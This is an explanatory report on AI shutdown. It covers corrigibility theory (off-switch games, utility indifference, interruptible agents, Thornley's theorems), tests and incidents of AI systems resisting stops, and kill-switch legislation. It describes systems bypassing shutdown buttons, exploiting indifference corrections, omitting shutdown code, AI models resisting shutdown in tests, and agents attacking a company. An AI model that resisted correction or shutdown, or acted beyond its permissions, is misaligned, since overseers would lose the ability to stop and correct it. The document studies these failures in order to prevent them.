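where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decisions follow the action's value more closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

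Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then wouldn't be able to tell which action was worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out the demands on the person's attention.

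Training can make people look less reliable than they are, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). People who rate a language model's answers usually have to pick the better of two, even when they can't compare them. They may then choose differently next time, and a system that learns from their choices treats the inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues would drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. They also argue that the system must estimate its uncertainty about what people want, which a model that produces a single score doesn't do.

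### When the system's picture of people is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a robot to do so a difficult open problem in itself. The result also assumes that the robot's beliefs about what the person might want are right. If a robot is 99% sure that an action is good when it is good only 60% of the time, it will bypass a person who errs in 5% of cases. It then gains an average of 2 per decision, instead of the 5.5 it would have gained by deferring.

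Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have the same effect. In one of Carey's games, a risky action yields either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one yields 1. Only the person knows which result the risky action would have. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it score the −50 result as +54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person advises, because it scores both possible results above the safe one. The −50 result therefore occurs in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the game can otherwise earn.

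Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. Carey then hard-codes the response so that the system always shuts down when told to. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores the advice. This earns 1 from each working system and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. However, the disasters return if the faulty system can avoid situations where the person can give the order.

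*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described a similar failure, in a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is not uncertain about the mistaken goal itself.

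Carey concludes that a system's response to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on everything the system has learned about human values. This seems right, for the same reason that a machine's emergency stop should not depend on its controller.

### When the system has private information

Bypassing the off-switch can be the best policy even if the robot's goal is correct and the person never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

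| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person must decide based only on the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the person agrees. With these choices, the average over both versions is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The four cases then yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. No other policy does as well, so an assistant that serves the person perfectly will bypass the off-switch half the time.

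If the assistant could report the code type first, the person would run only compatible code, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has observed. But a partial report can make it defer less, as can giving the person more information. Full reports are hardly realistic for large teams of AI agents, which produce more messages than any supervisor can read.

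The alternative is to change the assistant's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of goals that, in an adapted version of this game, guarantees the assistant is corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.

### Utility indifference

An older proposal is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone stops it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI could take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it scored equally well whether or not the detonator went off.

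Soares and colleagues tried to write down such a goal for a system with a shutdown button. They began with one score for normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. The system expects a score of 7. Lowering the chance of a press to 10% would raise this to 9.4, so the system would give up to 2.4 points to interfere with the button. If shutting down were worth 15, the system would instead gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

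To balance the two, the designer adds a correction to the shutdown score:

$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$

Here $a$ is the system's action before anyone decides whether to press the button, $U_N$ is the score for normal work and $U_S$ is the score for shutting down. With the correction, the system's expected total is the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any score to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, and no action scores higher than shutting down properly.

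But the system can exploit the correction. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would bring the score after a press to 10 as well. The system would therefore score 10 however the coin landed, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

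An indifferent system also has no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism in anything it builds. Suppose it writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines. It would leave out the code that makes them obey the shutdown button if doing so saved any effort. The machines might then keep running after someone pressed the button, but the system would lose nothing because the correction would make up for the poor shutdown score.

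Even if an AI system had the right incentives, someone would have to define what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues point out that if the system is constructing a building, halting all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

### Interrupting a system while it learns

Repeated stops can teach a system to avoid the task that gets it stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes carried in.

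Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice of action, so that the robot doesn't count it as part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimated values, $Q(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

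| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$ |

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, even if the robot doesn't take it. Its estimate for going outside therefore reflects the reward of 1 for carrying a box, even if a person often forces the robot to stop instead. Sarsa uses the value of the action that follows, including a forced stop, so its estimate drops towards 0.5.

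Sarsa needs only a small change, in that its update should use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had intervened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, with this change, both methods eventually learn to behave as though no further interruption will come. The proof requires the robot to still explore enough, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability may approach 1 over time.

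The guarantee covers what the robot eventually learns, not every action along the way, and it assumes that the designers chose the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can have this guarantee. They single out policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating values. Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models works this way.

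Acting as though no stop will come has a disadvantage too, because the system won't prepare for stops it could predict. If staff shut a robot down at two every morning, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong note that preparing for scheduled stops may require a completely different solution.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's three theorems suggest that choosing a better formula won't be enough to remove the difficulty. The first concerns a system that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, where these actions change only the chance of a press. The system will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the system's preferences are consistent, that it favours higher chances of better outcomes,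 and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

A system with no preference about the button could avoid both kinds of tampering. But according to the second theorem, a system that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

The third theorem is about patience, or how much weight a system gives to later rewards. Suppose a system earns one point per time step and discounts each point by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step it has to wait. Its future points are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 9, so cutting the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10% is worth 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the future is worth 99 and the same cut is worth 39.6. A patient system is more useful for long projects, but it will also give up more reward to avoid being shut down.

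Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about emergencies from the first theorem, because in an emergency someone has asked the system to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a system that respects people's wishes would also count disobedience as a reason not to continue. Such a system would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning only if it badly misunderstood people's wishes or barely took them into account.

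Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish this. But the reply assumes that the system interprets the request correctly and cares about it, and Carey's faulty system does neither. So the argument is a reason to expect a well-made system to stop, but it gives little reassurance about a badly made one.

Designers can use the theorems' conditions as a list of places to look for a solution, since any system that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them. Thornley has since proposed building systems that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such a system would try to do well in whatever time it had, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in 2026. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to change how long the game lasted. They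 learned to choose the length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available.

This indifference to length can greatly reduce an agent's reward. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, about half of the 100 it could have had. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax and thinks it is worth accepting only if resistance to shutdown turns out to be a serious enough problem.

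### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A more direct approach is to penalise the system for ignoring a stop, but if the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth more than 1,000 outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience to the stop command above every other consideration, so that no task, however valuable, can justify ignoring a stop. The system compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only when they tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first.

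Benavoli and colleagues also make the system's preference depend on the instruction. The system ranks shutting down higher if the person says to shut down, and staying on higher if the person says to continue. They intend this to remove any reason to seek or evade a shutdown. They admit that the rule, though simple, would be difficult for a system to learn from examples of people's choices.

Giving obedience absolute priority causes trouble when obedience is uncertain. Suppose that under one plan, the system completes a valuable job and has a 99.9% chance of obeying a later stop command. Under another, it spends the whole day checking its off-switch, achieves nothing else, and raises the chance to 99.91%. A system that gives strict priority to the chance of obedience must choose the second plan. Soares and colleagues warned of this kind of endless checking in a system that preserves its shutdown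 behaviour "at all costs".

A designer could avoid the problem by applying the priority only after someone gives the stop command, but then the system would have no special reason to keep the command working beforehand. Absolute priority is most convincing as a rule for responding to a stop, and other safeguards must ensure that the command gets through.

### Tests and incident records

Some leading AI models have sometimes failed to accept shutdown in tests. The tests were contrived, so the measured rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Thorstad notes that the most comprehensive study used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated the behaviour in two of the three most resistant models, but not in the third. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still, all three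 models they tested complied. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the behaviour, though a supervisor may not have time to word a command carefully in an emergency.

Records of real incidents give no sign that AI systems commonly resist being stopped, but they don't show how rare resistance is. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Perez attributes this to a lack of legal authority or technical means. Neither explanation implies that the systems resisted, although the cases that lacked technical means could include some in which they did.

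## Who may order an AI system to stop

A harmful AI system may keep running because nobody has the legal authority to halt it or because nobody has the technical means. Lawmakers can supply the authority, but if the means are missing, a new law won't help until engineers build them. In a study of AI incidents, Perez tries to establish which was missing, and the answer depends on the kind of harm.

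### Missing authority and missing technology

The 1,213 incidents mentioned earlier come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Perez left out 80 incidents used to develop the coding rules and 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest without access to each other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped.

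Of the 241 incidents in which a system was stopped, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Technical cutoffs built into the system, which are what most people picture as a kill switch, account for only 32. In more typical cases, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day after it began producing racist messages, and a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

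Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. In 340 of these, someone had a usable stop and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but there was a legal or technical gap. Perez counts the gap as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and as technical if the technology still had to be built.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
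|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows a legal gap. American courts kept using it for years after critics documented its errors, because no institution had the job of suspending it. A technical gap contributed to a death in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky, and no legal power could have stopped the car in time.

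Among systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, so the figure is weaker evidence about AI agents than it seems. Perez also found just two systems that resisted a stop or correction. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic unprompted despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

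The coding is only moderately reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Since most incidents had no stop, two coders answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time. The models' agreement was a little under halfway between that figure and 100%. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

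No agreement figure exists for the split between legal and technical gaps, which depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that people spread through platforms. Perez counted these cases as legal gaps because no law gave victims a remedy that worked across borders. But nobody can reliably screen such content in advance either, so another researcher might classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

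The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over, but did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash.

Finally, the database contains harms that became public. A stop that prevented a harm would probably never appear in it, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often dangerous AI goes unstopped in general. The finding about physical harm seems more reliable than the overall totals, since the deepfake convention hardly affects it.

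### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop an AI system only if the system is high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Many AI agents meet neither condition. For example, the online shop's agent that moved customer records would probably not need a stop button under the Act.

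Suppose a university buys a system that ranks applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the company that supplies the system (the *provider*) must enable the person overseeing it to bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), the university (the *deployer*) must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the university has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the national authority.

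Perez points out that the Act leaves a lot open. It doesn't define a safe state or set conditions for restarting. The university decides for itself whether it has reason to suspend the system, although it can't inspect the model and depends on the provider for information. If it suspends the system, other universities can keep using it. A national authority can give the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. But no authority can use the stop button, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

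Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. If the university substantially modifies the system, the university becomes the provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it must then give the university information and technical access, but mainly so that the university can show that the system complies with the Act. The Act doesn't oblige the company to help stop the system.

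Neither article applies yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for some types and August 2, 2028 for others, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. This power is designed to control whether a company may offer a model, not to halt an agent in the middle of a task.

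Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but because every agency has this power, it is unclear which one should act. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities order a suspension when a serious incident occurs. None of the forty provides for stopping a system at several points at once, which may be necessary when an agent runs on several companies' computers.

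### The person beside the button

Article 14 relies on a person to notice the problem and act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that rely on people in a similar way. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some let officials override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

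Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. People are poor at telling good advice from bad, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Promising oversight can do harm because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm.

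Much of this research concerns judgements about individual cases, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Stopping a visibly malfunctioning system should be easier, because the overseer doesn't have to be better than the machine at every decision. But many faults are hidden and rare, and the experiments on complacency and rare targets give little reason to expect an overseer to catch them.

An overseer who misses a fault may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the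 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the system's design had helped cause them.

A stop button can leave the person responsible for it taking the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented. An employee might oversee a system that makes 1,200 decisions an hour, or one every three seconds. If one of those decisions injures somebody, the company can call it human error because the employee had a stop button and didn't press it, even though nobody could have checked the decisions at that speed. The AI Act reduces this risk by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

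### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department issued the order against foreign users that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

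No American AI law lets an agency halt a running system. The department instead used export controls, which govern foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. It cited a demonstrated way around Fable's filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a new filter to block the bypass, and Fable returned after 19 days.

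The order was badly matched to the danger. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, so excluding foreigners would still have left it available to every American user. The actual withdrawal also took Mythos away from the defenders it was meant for. The stop ended more sensibly, with access returning in stages after Anthropic had fixed the stated problem.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security specific legal authority to order an AI system to stop.

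The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that uses a model only internally would therefore be exempt, and one that only publishes the weights for download may be exempt too. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year.

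Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. The Secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days, and would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also have to consider a graded scheme that starts with slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities, and that can move users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to adopt this scheme, but any emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

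The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. An incident qualifies if the system

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage,
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

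Incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspection.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

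The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is more than two weeks' revenue from the system. For a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system, it is less than a day's revenue, so paying the fine might be cheaper than stopping. But the government could also ask a court to intervene.

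The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June withdrawal and to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. As written, the bill might not have applied to either. It doesn't cover people getting around a filter when no harm results, so the Secretary could not have ordered the June stop on the grounds the government gave. The Hugging Face attack began in a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. A lawyer might argue that it stopped being a test once the agents were attacking a real company, but the bill doesn't settle this.

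Companies would also have a long time, 15 days, to tell the Secretary about an incident. On July 20, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, so its report would have been due on August 4, six days after it shut down the last version it had found running.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

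### California's change of position

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

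In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend shutoff mechanisms (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*).

Recommendations released on November 18 would let California order an immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency and would require companies to have verified shutdown procedures, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours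 instead of 15 days.

These are still only recommendations. Under current law, California receives reports of critical incidents but can't order a company to stop the model involved. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Many of the largest AI companies are based in the state, so a California order could affect users far outside it, much as the federal directive did in June.

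### Why Britain rejected the power

Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) describes in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the call on September 11, 2026, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still get it elsewhere or if developers abroad built another, as Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) recounts from a BBC report.

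In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is a statement of principle and gives no British official the power to stop an AI system.

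The government is right that a British order can't halt a model on a server in another country, or every downloaded copy, but the power could still be useful. An order could disconnect an agent running in a British data centre or cut its access to British hospitals and banks. Hugging Face protected itself this way in July, although it couldn't stop the attack at its source.

### Protection or danger

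Supporters of a public power to stop AI systems point out that a company loses revenue when it halts a model, and that most of the people the model might harm aren't its customers. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but none provides for halting one that is already running. The idea also seems popular. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, although people can answer such a question without weighing the drawbacks.

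One argument against giving officials this power is that they don't bear the losses from a needless shutdown, and they might use the threat of one to punish a company or force concessions from it. The June directive gives some grounds for this worry, because the public never saw the evidence behind it. A shutdown may also cut off hospitals or security teams that need the model at that moment. Foreign users are even more exposed, since they have no vote in the country that controls the switch.

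A power to stop systems also gives attackers a new target. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority, an impostor can shut it down. Companies would have to verify both who sent an order and whether that person was entitled to give it, which takes time in an emergency.

One argument against legislation is that the government would have no kill switch without a kill switch law. The June episode weakens that argument, because the government found one within three days of Fable's release. Officials are likely to improvise again, so a law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal seems safer than an unpublished directive, provided that Congress makes the law the only way to order a system to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't do this, because it leaves export controls in place.

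The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. Perez proposes that every emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and lapse after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The order should also state what the company must do to resume and who decides whether it has done so. Under the bill as introduced, a company that fixed the fault on the third day might still have to wait for a court to let it restart.

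## Why operators disable the human check

A law can require a stop button or a human overseer, but the people who run the system decide each day whether to leave the check in use. Factory workers bypass safety switches, and managers drop reviews that never seem to find anything. Sometimes they are right to, because a check takes time on every action and helps only with the few that go wrong. Whether to keep it depends partly on how that time compares with the harm it prevents.

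### What a check is worth

A hypothetical online pharmacy uses software to fill prescriptions. A pharmacist looks at each order before it ships and can block it. One order in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, which does $10,000 of harm on average. Each good order earns the pharmacy $10. The pharmacist misses 5% of the dangerous orders and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones.

The check's value to the pharmacy, per order, is

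$V = p(1-m)sH - (1-p)fG - T$

Here $p$ is the share of orders that are dangerous, $m$ is the share of dangerous orders that the pharmacist misses, $H$ is the harm, and $s$ is the fraction of that harm the pharmacy pays for. $G$ is the gain from a good order, $f$ is the share of good orders wrongly blocked, and $T$ is the cost of the pharmacist's time.

If the pharmacy pays for all the harm, the check saves it $9.50 an order and costs it about 50 cents in lost sales, a net gain of about $9.00. The check also takes a minute of the pharmacist's time, which costs $1 at $60 an hour and reduces the gain to about $8.00. The table shows how the gain changes in other circumstances.

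| Situation | Value in dollars, ignoring time | Value after a minute's review |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| Only one order in 10,000 is dangerous | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| The pharmacist misses 60% of dangerous orders | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| The pharmacy pays for a fifth of the harm | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| The pharmacist misses 60% and the pharmacy pays a fifth | 0.30 | −0.70 |

Better software makes the human check less valuable to everyone. When one order in 10,000 is dangerous, the check costs more than it saves, and the pharmacy can reasonably drop it.

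Inattention also lowers the check's value, and the complacency experiments suggest we should expect it here. But dropping the check would then lose $2.50 an order, whereas restoring the pharmacist's attention would gain $5.50.

When patients bear most of the harm, the check's combined value to patients and the pharmacy stays the same, but the pharmacy's own benefit falls to 40 cents an order. If the pharmacist is also inattentive, the pharmacy saves 70 cents an order by dropping the check, even though it is still worth $2.50 overall.

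The pharmacy also has to guess how often its software goes wrong. Even if one order in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 orders contain no dangerous ones. The manager might well conclude from that clean record that the pharmacist was wasting time.

### Guards that workers bypass

Factory machines provide some of the best data on how often people disable a safeguard that slows them down. A guard door usually has an *interlock*, which lets the machine run only while the door is closed. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examines how often workers bypass such devices, and why. The study was done for the predecessor of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers.

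A survey collected 940 questionnaires from safety inspectors, company safety specialists and other people on insurers' training courses. Respondents estimated that, on average, just under 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed, permanently or temporarily. The company safety specialists put the share at just under a third. Nobody counted the devices, so these figures are informed guesses. When asked for reasons, 22% of respondents mentioned saving time, 14% pressure to work fast and 7% higher output.

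Inspectors also filled in 202 questionnaires about bypassed machines they came across. Bypassing a machine had taken 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the bypasses needed no specially made or purchased tool. Most of the machines were less than ten years old. Of those that workers had bypassed for automatic running or setting up, 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device.

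Workers who disabled a guard for a special task left it disabled during normal operation in 69% of cases.

Operators seem to underestimate the danger of the bypass. Shifting the risk to other people can't explain most of the bypassing, because the operators' own hands are at risk. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since people come to believe that nothing ever happens after a thousand uneventful occasions.

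They also depend on the inspectors' ratings being roughly correct. Inspectors could be too cautious, but 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had happened at the 202 machines, which suggests the danger was real. However, the study did not compare these machines with ones that had working guards, and the bypass did not necessarily cause every accident.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety specialists. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, 10% of them permanently. The older figure of 37% refers to devices rather than machines and covers a narrower range of industries, so the difference doesn't show a decline. In wood and metal processing, the new figure was 39.6%. Still, 57% of respondents thought bypassing had become rarer over the previous ten years, while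 18.5% thought it had become more common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards.

People most often bypass the safeguards that get in their way most. In the survey, 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said the same of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices, which interfere less with the work.

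DGUV also compared companies by whether a superior had known of a bypass:

| | Superior knew | Superior did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently bypassed safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by a bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

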